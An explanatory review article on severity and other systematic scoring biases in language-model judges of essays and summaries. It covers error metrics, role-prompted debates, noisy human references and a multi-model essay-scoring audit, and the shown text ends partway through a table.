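# Systematic scoring bias in language-model judges of subjective tasks: severity, assigned roles and consensus

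## How language models score text and how their scores are checked

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write text in response to an instruction, called the prompt. An LLM prompted to score a piece of work, or to choose between two pieces, is acting as an LLM judge. Researchers and companies use LLM judges on essays, summaries, chatbot replies and much else, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are also cheaper than human raters, but they count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer. They do poorly on open-ended writing, where a good text may share few words with any reference answer.

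A judge may rank essays in the wrong order. It may also rank them roughly as teachers would but score nearly all of them too low. This second error is easy to miss because the usual checks don't measure the overall level of the scores.

### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes an item and some accompanying material and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divides the scoring prompt into a description of the task, the item, a rubric and, optionally, a reference answer. The rubric states the criteria and what each point on the scale means. The reference answer is an exemplary solution. It is different from the reference score, which is the score that people gave the item.

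Suppose a class has written essays on whether schools should ban phones. One pupil argues that phones distract everybody, gives a single example from her own class, and stops without a conclusion. The prompt contains the essay question, her essay, and a rubric for scoring content, organisation and expression from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The judge might return a score and a one-sentence explanation, called a rationale, for each criterion: 3 for content (the claim rests on one example), 2 for organisation (the ending is missing) and 4 for expression (the sentences read easily). If two teachers gave the same essay 3 and 4 for content, its reference score for content is 3.5.

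The example is invented but follows a real design. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) print the prompts they used in *Beyond Consensus* to score Korean essays on these three criteria. Their rubric describes a 3 as a mixture of strengths and weaknesses and a 4 as good work with minor weaknesses. The judge must return a whole number and a rationale for every criterion, plus one overall score, and is instructed to use the full range of the scale. Such details affect the scores. When Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, without changing their wording, GPT-4o changed its score on about 24% of the 2,780 responses in one test set.

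Some judges give only an overall score, some score by criterion, and some do both. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that grades an answer from 1 to 3 on four qualities, including accuracy and coherence, and then from 1 to 5 as a whole. Separate scores show a pupil what to work on. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of twelve judges on 2,377 essays, found that scores returned in a single answer partly reflect one common impression, an effect that specialists in educational testing call halo. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

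These are all cases of absolute scoring, in which the judge gives one item one grade. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues report that LLMs and people agree more closely when they compare items than when they grade them. But absolute scoring is often more practical, as Li and colleagues point out, because there may be nothing to compare an item with. For example, a teacher with one essay and a pass mark needs a grade. If a judge is equally harsh on every essay, pairwise comparison can't reveal it, because the harshness doesn't change which essay the judge picks. Severity, the tendency to score lower than a stated standard, therefore mostly concerns absolute scores.

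### Tasks with no single right answer

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that in mathematics and programming a computer can often determine whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. No such procedure exists for the phone essay, because its quality is a matter of judgement and competent teachers will give it different marks. Tasks like this are called subjective.

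Some rating tasks are more subjective than others. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had people rate about 500 sentences for positive or negative feeling and about 500 others for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement among the raters was 0.86 for feeling and 0.68 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The LLM judges also matched the human ratings less closely on toxicity. Of 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale, 83% missed the human toxicity ratings by more than half a point on average, compared with 3% for feeling.

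Since people disagree, researchers usually use the average of several raters' scores as the reference. Song and colleagues averaged two raters for each Korean essay and three for each item in SummEval, a public collection of machine-written news summaries. Averaging two or three raters evens out some individual quirks, but the result is still an estimate, and how high it is depends on scoring conventions. The Korean raters marked content out of 25 and the other two criteria out of 10, and the researchers rescaled these marks to five points. A content mark of 20 therefore became a 4, whether or not the raters would have chosen the description of a 4 in the judge's rubric.

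*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences between how human raters and LLM judges were asked to score text. The original SummEval raters scored five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies compared those ratings with scores from LLM judges that used other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes a different definition of fluency or none at all. When an LLM judge scores higher or lower overall than the human raters, the gap can come from these differences as well as from the judge.

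### One judge, a panel or a debate

The simplest arrangement is the solo judge, a single model that scores without seeing any other judge's output. In a panel, several judges score independently and a fixed rule combines their scores. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel from three smaller models made by different companies. They took a vote when answers were marked right or wrong, and an average when scores ran from 1 to 5. Medical researchers used a similar panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) because they needed more than 10,000 scores for the output of ten models on 300 patient records, far more than their expert panels could supply. Three LLMs scored everything separately and the researchers took the mean. The three agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than the human experts,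 so agreement among judges does not guarantee agreement with people.

In a multi-agent debate, the judges confer. Song and colleagues tested a version with two judges, who first score the text independently. Each then reads the other's scores and rationale and either keeps or revises its own scores. They repeat this exchange for four rounds. The consensus score is the mean of their final scores, which may still differ. Other debate systems, such as *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also average or vote at the end without requiring the judges to agree.

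Both arrangements are meant to reduce the bias and variance of a single judge, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). The members of a panel cannot influence one another, so one member's mistake affects only its own score until the scores are averaged. In a debate, one judge can persuade another to correct a mistake or to make one.

### Role prompts and the analogy with human raters

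Debates often use role prompts, which give each judge a stance or an identity. In Song et al.'s essay experiment, the strict judge is told to assume that the essay has flaws and to score a criterion 3 or lower unless it finds specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge is told to give 3 or higher unless it finds an obvious flaw. Roles can also represent kinds of people. In a criminal sentencing system described by You et al., some of the LLMs act as professional judges and others as lay judges.

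Designers reasonably expected varied roles to help, because careful studies with human raters seldom rely on one person, whose taste or bad day would affect every score. Chan and colleagues modelled their system on this practice, with each persona meant to attend to something the others overlook. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of such systems, says that debate should bring evaluation closer to the way several human annotators work, and gives the example of a critic whose job includes pointing out that the first scorer was too lenient. Verga and colleagues justify panels by citing the older practice of pooling human annotations to even out personal bias and error.

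The statistical part of this argument depends on what kind of error the raters make. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which consistently go in the same direction. If one rater is too harsh on an essay and another too generous, their average is closer to the truth than at least one of their scores, and with many independent raters such errors largely cancel. But if all the raters are too harsh, the average is too harsh as well, however many raters there are. Human examiners at least differ in training and experience. In Song and colleagues' main experiments, the same model plays both the strict and the lenient judge, so the two judges differ only in their prompts and share any bias the model has.

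### Measures of agreement with people

Studies in this field often use four measures. The signed error is the judge's score minus the reference score, so a negative average over many items means the judge tends to score lower than the reference. Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the gap between the two scores, regardless of direction, and weights large gaps more heavily. Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the items matches the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters give the same verdict than they would by chance.

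None of these measures is enough on its own. An average signed error near zero can hide large errors in both directions, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report the average size of the errors. Spearman correlation cannot detect a constant bias, because subtracting one point from every score leaves the order of the essays unchanged. Kappa may fall when a judge is severe, but as Sunkavalli observes, a reader cannot tell from a low kappa whether the judge is 30 points too high or 190 too low.

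According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the early studies that gave LLM judges credibility relied mainly on correlation with human scores. Many later studies don't compare the judge with people. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and checked samples of the results by hand. Of 3,334 papers on text generation, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37%) tested the judge against human judgements. In 2025 alone, 46% of all the papers used an LLM judge and 16% validated one. Another 179 papers used both LLM and human evaluation without comparing them, although about three quarters of these had measured at least one criterion both ways and so had data for a comparison.

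### Where the scores go

LLM judges are best known for scoring benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. A program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem. For open-ended work, an LLM judge can assess the answer against a rubric and turn that assessment into a number, a method that *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls rubric-based rewards. Usually one model is the only judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how this method extends reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. Developers also use judges to filter machine-written training data, and schools and testing services have begun to use them to grade student writing.

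A constant shift in scores does little harm in some of these uses. If one judge scores every model on a benchmark half a point too low, the ranking stays the same. The shift matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the judge is severe, a developer who keeps only training examples that score 4 or more will discard good ones, and a pupil near the pass mark may fail.

Sunkavalli measured how large this effect can be, using 977 Brazilian practice essays marked on the 0 to 1,000 scale of the national school-leaving examination. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the more severe judges in the audit, disagreed with the human reference mostly in one direction. It failed essays that the reference passed in 56% of all cases, and passed essays that the reference failed in 1%. The human marks came from online correction services and contain errors, but those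 errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

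## What it means for a judge to score too low

Nova Lite's many wrong fails suggest that its scores are too low, but they don't show by how much, and their number would change if the pass mark moved. A judge's bias, which is its average signed error (judge's score minus reference score), measures the difference directly. A judge with a bias of −0.5 is severe by half a point, while a positive bias means the judge is lenient.

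A judge scores too low only relative to some standard, which has to be stated. The standard might be the average of two trained teachers, one particular examiner, or the average of all the judges in a study. Sunkavalli measured the severity of twelve judges first against the human reference and then against the judges' own average. Changing the standard moved the zero point but not the order of the judges or the distance between the most lenient and the most severe. This happens because the reference cancels out of the difference between two judges' biases when they score the same essays. A claim that one judge is harsher than another therefore depends much less on the human scores than a claim that a judge is harsher than people.

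### Three judges with different faults

Suppose four essays have human scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three judges score them as follows.

| | Scores | Errors | Bias | RMSE | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2, 3, 4, 5 | | | | |
| Judge A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge B | 3, 2, 5, 4 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Judge C | 3, 3, 4, 4 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

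Judge A is severe, which means it scores every essay a point too low. Judge B's scores are right on average, but it puts essays of similar quality in the wrong order. Judge C's scores are also right on average, but it uses only the middle of the scale, which is called compression.

A and B have the same RMSE for entirely different reasons. An identity separates them:

RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

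The identity follows from writing each error as the bias plus a remainder, squaring the sum, and averaging the squares. The cross term disappears because the remainders average zero. The result is 1 = 1 + 0 for A, 1 = 0 + 1 for B, and 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 for C. Adding one point to each of A's scores would remove all of A's error, but adding a constant to B's or C's scores would not reduce theirs.

The variance of the errors can be split again, which separates B's fault from C's:

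variance of the errors = (S_J − S_H)² + 2 × S_J × S_H × (1 − r)

S_J and S_H are the standard deviations of the judge's and the human scores, and r is the Pearson correlation between them. The first term measures the difference in spread. The second measures how poorly the two sets of scores align, apart from differences in level and spread. B's scores are as spread out as the human scores, so its whole error of 1 is in the second term. C's error of 0.5 consists of 0.38 from compression and 0.12 from imperfect alignment. The alignment is imperfect because C gives the same score to essays that people scored differently.

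If B's swaps were random error, with different neighbours swapped each time it scored the essays, the average of many runs would approach the human scores. Averaging wouldn't help if B always swapped the same ones. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated scoring, so Sunkavalli had every judge score every Brazilian essay at least three times. Differences between repeats made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, while lasting disagreements between judges about particular essays made up 14.3%. Averaging several runs reduces the differences between repeats, but not the lasting disagreements or severity.

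Bias also depends on which essays the judge receives. On the two weaker essays in the example, C's average error is +0.5, and on the two stronger ones it is −0.5. A researcher who tested C only on good essays would call it severe. The ends of the scale add to this effect, since an essay with a reference score of 5 can be marked too low but not too high. The summaries that Song and colleagues took from SummEval have an average human score of 4.285, which leaves 0.7 points of room above the average and 3.3 below. In a collection like that, careless scoring tends to produce a downward bias even when the judge is not harsh.

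### Why rank correlation and pairwise comparison miss severity

A is the best of the three judges by both Spearman correlation and pairwise comparison. The four essays form six pairs, and A orders all six correctly. B gets four right and two wrong, while C gets four right and ties the other two. But A scores every essay one point too low, and neither measure reflects this. With a pass mark of 3, A fails an essay that people would pass.

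Severity can also create false differences when it varies between the groups that a researcher wants to compare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a case with four experimental conditions that don't differ in quality. The judge does well on the usual measures of agreement with people, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 and a weighted kappa of 0.66. (Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.) Yet an analysis of its raw scores found a false difference in every repetition. After a correction based on a human-scored sample, the main test found one in 15 of 300 repetitions, the 5% that its threshold allows. A shift common to all four conditions could not have created differences between them, so the judge's bias must have varied between conditions, which an overall average would not have revealed.

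Correlation can also make a good judge look bad. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, notes that correlation falls when all the items are of similar quality, even if the judge and people agree closely. Small errors are then enough to change the items' ranking.

### Noise in the human scores

Human raters disagree, so their scores are not exact, as assumed so far, and the effect of their errors depends on the measure. Suppose each rater's score contains an independent random error of typical size σ. The average of k raters then has a typical error of σ/√k, which is 0.71σ for two raters and 0.58σ for three. This remaining error inflates every judge's RMSE and lowers its correlation. It affects the bias much less, because errors in both directions cancel over a large number of essays.

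People can therefore disagree about individual essays and still provide a reliable standard for the overall level of scores. Sunkavalli's second collection, ASAP, contains English school essays that two trained raters scored independently. On the four sets in the audit, the two raters' scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77, but their averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range. Random disagreement can't explain a judge's average being a fifth of the range below both of theirs. The two raters may still share a convention about what score a good essay deserves.

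Noise is more misleading when a researcher sorts essays by their human scores to see whether a judge treats weak and strong work differently. Suppose 100 essays all deserve a 3. A rater who makes random errors gives 25 of them a 2, 50 a 3 and 25 a 4. A perfect judge gives them all a 3. When the essays are sorted by the rater's scores, the judge seems one point too generous to the 25 "weak" essays and one point too harsh on the 25 "strong" ones. This is regression to the mean, which occurs here because the rater's errors decided which group each essay entered and the judge didn't repeat those errors. A second rater with independent errors would also average 3 in every group.

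In Sunkavalli's results for the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the judges averaged 62 points above the reference for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. These figures probably overstate how much the judges compressed the scale, because each essay has only one reference score, and errors in that score affected both the sorting of the essays and the comparison with the judges. The ASAP essays allowed a cleaner test, in which one rater's scores sorted the essays and the other's served as the standard. In two of the four sets, all eleven judges still became harsher as the essays improved, so compression is real on some tasks. The typical judge showed no such pattern in the third set, and the pattern was reversed in the fourth, which consists of long narratives.

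### How well a person would have done

A noisy reference makes it unclear how much agreement to expect of a judge. Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled human score to the agreement between individual people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison favours the judge. Pooling removes much of the noise from the score the judge is compared with, while agreement between two people is affected by the noise in both their scores.

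In *M-GATE*, the average of three LLM judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people. *M-GATE* describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people, which was about 0.71 between pairs. But averaging improves reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts by how much, implies that a second panel of three such people would correlate with the first at about 0.88 if the raters are interchangeable. The LLM panel did roughly as well as one additional person would have, and worse than a second panel of three would have.

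He and colleagues built their fairer baseline from the ratings themselves by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that rater's scores with the median of the others, much as one compares a judge with a pooled score. They applied this to three collections from software engineering: 1,163 summaries of computer code with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (short notes in which programmers describe a change) with six ratings each, and 124 code samples that nine students rated for readability. For each collection, they used the judge that had performed best in the original study. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

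| Task and criterion | Judge and pooled score | People with one another | Held-out person and pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java code: adequacy of content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge is ahead of people in the usual comparison but behind them in the matched one. Its lead on readability becomes a deficit of 0.12, which is not statistically significant with 124 samples.

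Earlier research suggested that judges do especially well on items that people dispute, and the raw figures fit this. On the half of the commit messages where ratings of the "why" criterion differed most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled score was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was only 0.40. However, a held-out person reached 0.57, which removes most of GPT-4's lead. The rest nearly vanished when He and colleagues used three of the raters to pick out the disputed messages and the other three to evaluate the judge. GPT-4 kept a small advantage when they compared it with the raters one at a time.

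The disputed code summaries needed a different check, because the matched baseline helps little with only three raters. GPT-4-turbo still led by 0.43 on these summaries after matching. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two to decide which summaries counted as disputed. This human "judge" led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed about them makes those raters look unreliable, so anyone whose scores weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison.

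Newer models gave largely similar results. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as solo judges, along with two systems that combine several assessments from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. CodeVisionary has agents score separately and then negotiate, while SE-Jury merges the verdicts of several judging strategies. All five fell significantly below the matched baseline on commit messages and on nearly every criterion for code summaries, except that CodeVisionary matched the human level on conciseness. On readability, the three solo judges reached 0.17 to 0.19, against 0.40 for a held-out person. CodeVisionary reached 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, neither significantly different from the human figure.

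The extra agents may not explain the readability result. To compare the systems with GPT-5.4-mini working alone, He and colleagues computed a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is based on the distance between the judge's score and each person's, gives more weight to items on which people agree, and sets random scoring at 0 and a typical human rater at 1. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 0.99, CodeVisionary 1.13 and SE-Jury 1.09, with widely overlapping margins of error. On the "why" of commit messages, the single model scored 0.62, CodeVisionary 0.53 and SE-Jury 0.05. Using several assessments helped on some criteria and hurt on others.

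None of these results measures severity. Distances don't show whether a judge scored too high or too low, and alpha falls whether a judge shifts all its scores or ranks the items in the wrong order. If the human scores in the four-essay example were unanimous, the formula for Human-Ceiling Agreement would give Judge A and Judge B 0.23 each and Judge C 0.54. Judge A would be closer to random scoring than to a human rater, even though it orders the essays perfectly. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the three newer solo judges scored between −0.32 and −0.42, which is worse than random. They may have been consistently too harsh, consistently too generous or bad at judging conciseness, and only the signed errors would show which.

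### When the conversion of marks creates a shift

Noise mainly distorts RMSE and correlation, whereas a difference in scoring conventions can change the measured bias without affecting the correlation. For example, Song and colleagues rescaled the Korean essay marks to five points using the formula raw mark ÷ maximum mark × 5, while the judge's rubric defines 3 as average. The converted human scores have a mean of 3.486, so the raters awarded about 70% of the available marks. Suppose they considered 70% the normal mark for an average essay. The formula converts that mark to 3.5, but a judge that agreed completely with the raters would give the essay a 3, producing an error of −0.5.

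The bottom of the scale can distort the comparison in the other direction. The judge can't score below 1, but the formula converts a raw mark of 0 to 0. Song and colleagues don't say where the raw scales start. If they start at 0, a conversion that matches both ends of the two scales would be 1 + 4 × (raw mark ÷ maximum mark). That would raise the human mean to 3.79 and make every judge look 0.3 points more severe. If they start at a fifth of the maximum, the original formula already matches both ends.

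These uncertainties are larger than some of the gaps they affect. The neutral solo judges in the experiment averaged 3.345, which is 0.14 below the human mean, and either assumption would change that gap by more than 0.14. The difference between a neutral judge's average and a strict judge's is more reliable, because both used the same rubric on the same essays and the human mean cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. Comparisons of RMSE still depend on the human scores. If every human score in the four-essay example dropped by a point, Judge A would have no error, and a judge that had matched the old scores exactly would be a point too lenient. The conversion can therefore change which of two procedures is closer to the human scores, but not how far apart the procedures' average scores are.

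One remedy is to have the judge work with the human examiners' own scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in German law, follows German legal grading practice in its prompt and converts the judge's total out of 100 to the 0-to-18 scale used for those grades. Another remedy is to repeat the experiment on data that needs no conversion, such as SummEval, whose raters already used a scale of 1 to 5. A shift that appears on both the essays and the summaries is unlikely to come from the conversion formula alone.

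### Disagreement as information

Measuring a judge against a single reference score, however carefully computed, means assuming that there is one right answer. Suppose two teachers give an essay a 2 because it doesn't address the question, and two others give it a 4 because it is original and well written. If the reference is their average, a judge that gives the essay a 3 has an error of zero, even though none of the teachers gave it a 3.

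Even one rater may find several scores defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) attribute this to missing context and vague definitions of qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. Most rating tasks force the rater to choose one option, which hides the others. The alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

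A judge can score too low because of how it chooses between scores it would accept. Suppose a teacher and a judge would both accept either a 3 or a 4 for an essay. Told to pick one, the teacher picks 4 and the judge picks 3. The signed error is −1, even though they agree about the essay. A judge that always picks the lower score in such cases will fail more pupils than the teacher does, without having a lower opinion of their work. Judges do seem to differ in how they make these choices. For ratings of fluency in SummEval, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had chosen a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the judge.

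Researchers can't recover this from forced choices afterwards. Guerdan and colleagues prove that many different patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options apply. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 models, they found that a judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform as much as 31% worse than the one their own method selected. That figure depends on assumptions about human raters, because the existing datasets contained no human response sets and they had to simulate a range of them.

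The researchers first recommend telling raters in the instructions how to resolve a tie, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing those. If forced choices already exist, a small additional sample rated with both forced choices and response sets can be used to estimate the missing information; 100 items worked nearly as well as complete data. Where only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend comparing the whole distribution of ratings, not just the most common rating. This advice applies to scales with separate options, such as 1 to 5, but not to continuous scales.

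*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses individual ratings to decide whether an LLM may replace a human rater. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or the omitted rater is closer to the remaining raters. For numerical scores, closer means a lower RMSE. The LLM gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

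A judge can pass this test and still be severe. Suppose that on every essay one rater gives the right score, one gives a point more and one gives a point less, with the raters swapping these roles at random. A judge that always gives the lowest of the three scores is exactly one point too severe. Its scores are closer to those of the other two raters than the highest scorer's are, less close than the middle scorer's, and exactly as close as the lowest scorer's. Overall it does as well as a typical rater, so with the allowance and enough essays it passes. But its errors never cancel out over many essays, as each rater's do. Calderon and colleagues designed the test to show whether an LLM is as good as one more rater. Someone who needs correct pass marks also has to check the signed error.

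Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, extended the idea to datasets in which different people rated different items. Their test replaces one human rating per item with the LLM's and checks whether agreement within the group drops. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues also qualify the claim that disagreement is information, arguing that the signal raters share is what matters when the ratings will be used to train or evaluate a model. If the aim is to represent different points of view, the test should be run separately for each group of raters, because a judge can pass the ordinary test while disagreeing with a smaller group. They advise using the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2. Below that, people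 share too little of a standard for the test to show whether the LLM preserves it, and calling a judge half a point too severe means little.

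## Whether judges working alone score low or high

Most LLM judges tested on student essays score them too low, while most of those tested on research papers or the work of AI agents score too high. Differences between models, scales and prompts also affect the error, and some are large enough to change its direction.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

The fullest evidence of harshness is Sunkavalli's audit from August 2026, which was pre-registered, with the hypotheses and rules of analysis fixed before any scores were collected. The twelve judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model from Alibaba. They scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on the five criteria of the Brazilian examination, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays from four sets, each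 with its own scale. Claude Sonnet 4 was missing from the English half because the provider cut off access to it partway through. Every participating judge scored each essay at least three times. The prompt gave the criteria and asked only for scores, with no rationale.

The first four columns of figures are for the Portuguese essays, in points out of 1,000. The last column gives the average bias across the four English sets, as a percentage of each set's score range.

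| Judge | Bias | Correlation with people | RMSE | RMSE without the bias | Bias in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 | −19% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 | −12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 | −21% |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 | −16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 | −22% |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 | −17% |
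| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 | −17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 | −18% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 | −22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 | −18% |

On the Portuguese essays, eleven of the twelve judges scored below the human reference. The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, or 44 points per criterion, which is more than a full step on the scale. Yet all twelve correlations with the human scores lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.53, although their average scores differ by 149 points.

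The Portuguese results are better evidence that judges differ from one another than that they are harsh. The twelve judges' average bias is −88 points, measured against human scores from online correction services. If those services mark about 90 points too generously, the typical judge in the audit isn't harsh.

The English essays provide a firmer standard, because their two trained raters gave almost the same average scores. All eleven judges scored below these raters on all four sets, by between 1% of the score range (Qwen3 32B on long narratives) and 42% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first set). Sunkavalli also tried a pass mark of 4 on the first set, which is scored from 1 to 6, and treated one trained rater's verdicts as correct. For the median judge, 66% of all the essays passed with this rater but failed with the judge. The figure for the other trained rater was 4%.

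A judge's severity on one collection doesn't reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but in English it scored essays too low by 19% of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest in Portuguese and only the sixth harshest of eleven in English. The average bias of the eleven judges also varied with the type of essay; it was −31% on one English set and −8% on another. The collections differed in language, scale, writers' ages and human raters, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause.

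Sunkavalli asked the eleven judges for a single overall score instead of five separate scores on 125 of the Portuguese essays. This change alone moved severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. Some judges became harsher and others more lenient.

Rewording the scoring guide barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe in Portuguese (a rank agreement of 0.89). In English the agreement was only 0.56, below Sunkavalli's criterion of 0.8, so the English ranking partly reflects the particular prompt. The gap between the most lenient and most severe judges changed less, from 33% of the range on the first set with the old wording to 26% with the new. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) to zero changed no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

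### What remains after removing the offset

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, has the largest RMSE in the table, but most of its error is a shift common to all essays. Since RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors, removing that shift leaves an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the lenient judge, the same calculation gives √(183² − 30²), or about 180 points. With each judge's bias removed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most accurate of the twelve and Llama 3.3 70B is the least accurate.

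This reversal comes less from how well each judge understands essays than from how widely it spreads its scores. Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. This figure and the correlations in the table imply that Llama 3.3 70B's scores are about as spread out as the human ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's are roughly half as spread out. With a correlation near 0.5, a judge gives many of its very high and very low scores to the wrong essays, which produces large errors. The spread that minimises RMSE is the correlation multiplied by the human standard deviation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 that is about 95 points, close to its actual spread.

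The same figure of 180 is the RMSE that would result from giving every essay the average human score. Seven of the twelve judges did worse than that before correction, and Llama 3.3 70B only matched it afterwards. Errors in the human scores inflate all these numbers, so the judges may be better than they look. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's RMSE with the RMSE between the two trained raters. The best judge did slightly better than this benchmark on the long narratives (2.63 against 2.74), but on the other three sets its error was 33% to 88% larger.

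Severity might also distort which judge is chosen, because weighted kappa falls when a judge's scores are shifted. Sunkavalli therefore removed each judge's average shift and ranked the judges again by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only differences in kappa above about 0.11.

Subtracting one number corrects a judge's scores only if the judge is equally severe on weak and strong essays. On two of the four English sets, severity differed between weak and strong essays. The difference remained when the essays were sorted by one human rater's scores and the judge was compared with the other rater, which rules out regression to the mean as the cause. From the weakest essays to the strongest, the typical judge's signed error fell by 0.72 points on a set whose scores span 5 points, and by 3.28 on a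 set that spans 12. The same comparison between the two human raters showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

The finding did not hold on the other two sets. On the long narratives, the typical judge was harshest on the weak ones, and its signed error rose by 2.04 points out of 25 as quality increased.

### Stricter on grammar than on ideas

A second large study shows that severity also varies between criteria. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested three Llama 3.1 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The models scored almost 40,000 essays from three collections, with one prompt that gave only the names of the criteria and the scale, and another that gave the full rubric. Averaged over each collection, the bias was negative for all five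 models with both prompts, from −0.05 to −1.57 points.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with people, show how its scores differed from theirs on each criterion. The scale runs from 1 to 6 for overall quality and from 1 to 5 for the other criteria.

| Collection | Criterion | Bias, names only | Bias, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school essays | Overall quality | −0.39 | −0.05 |
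| Essays by English learners | Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| | Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| | Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| | Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
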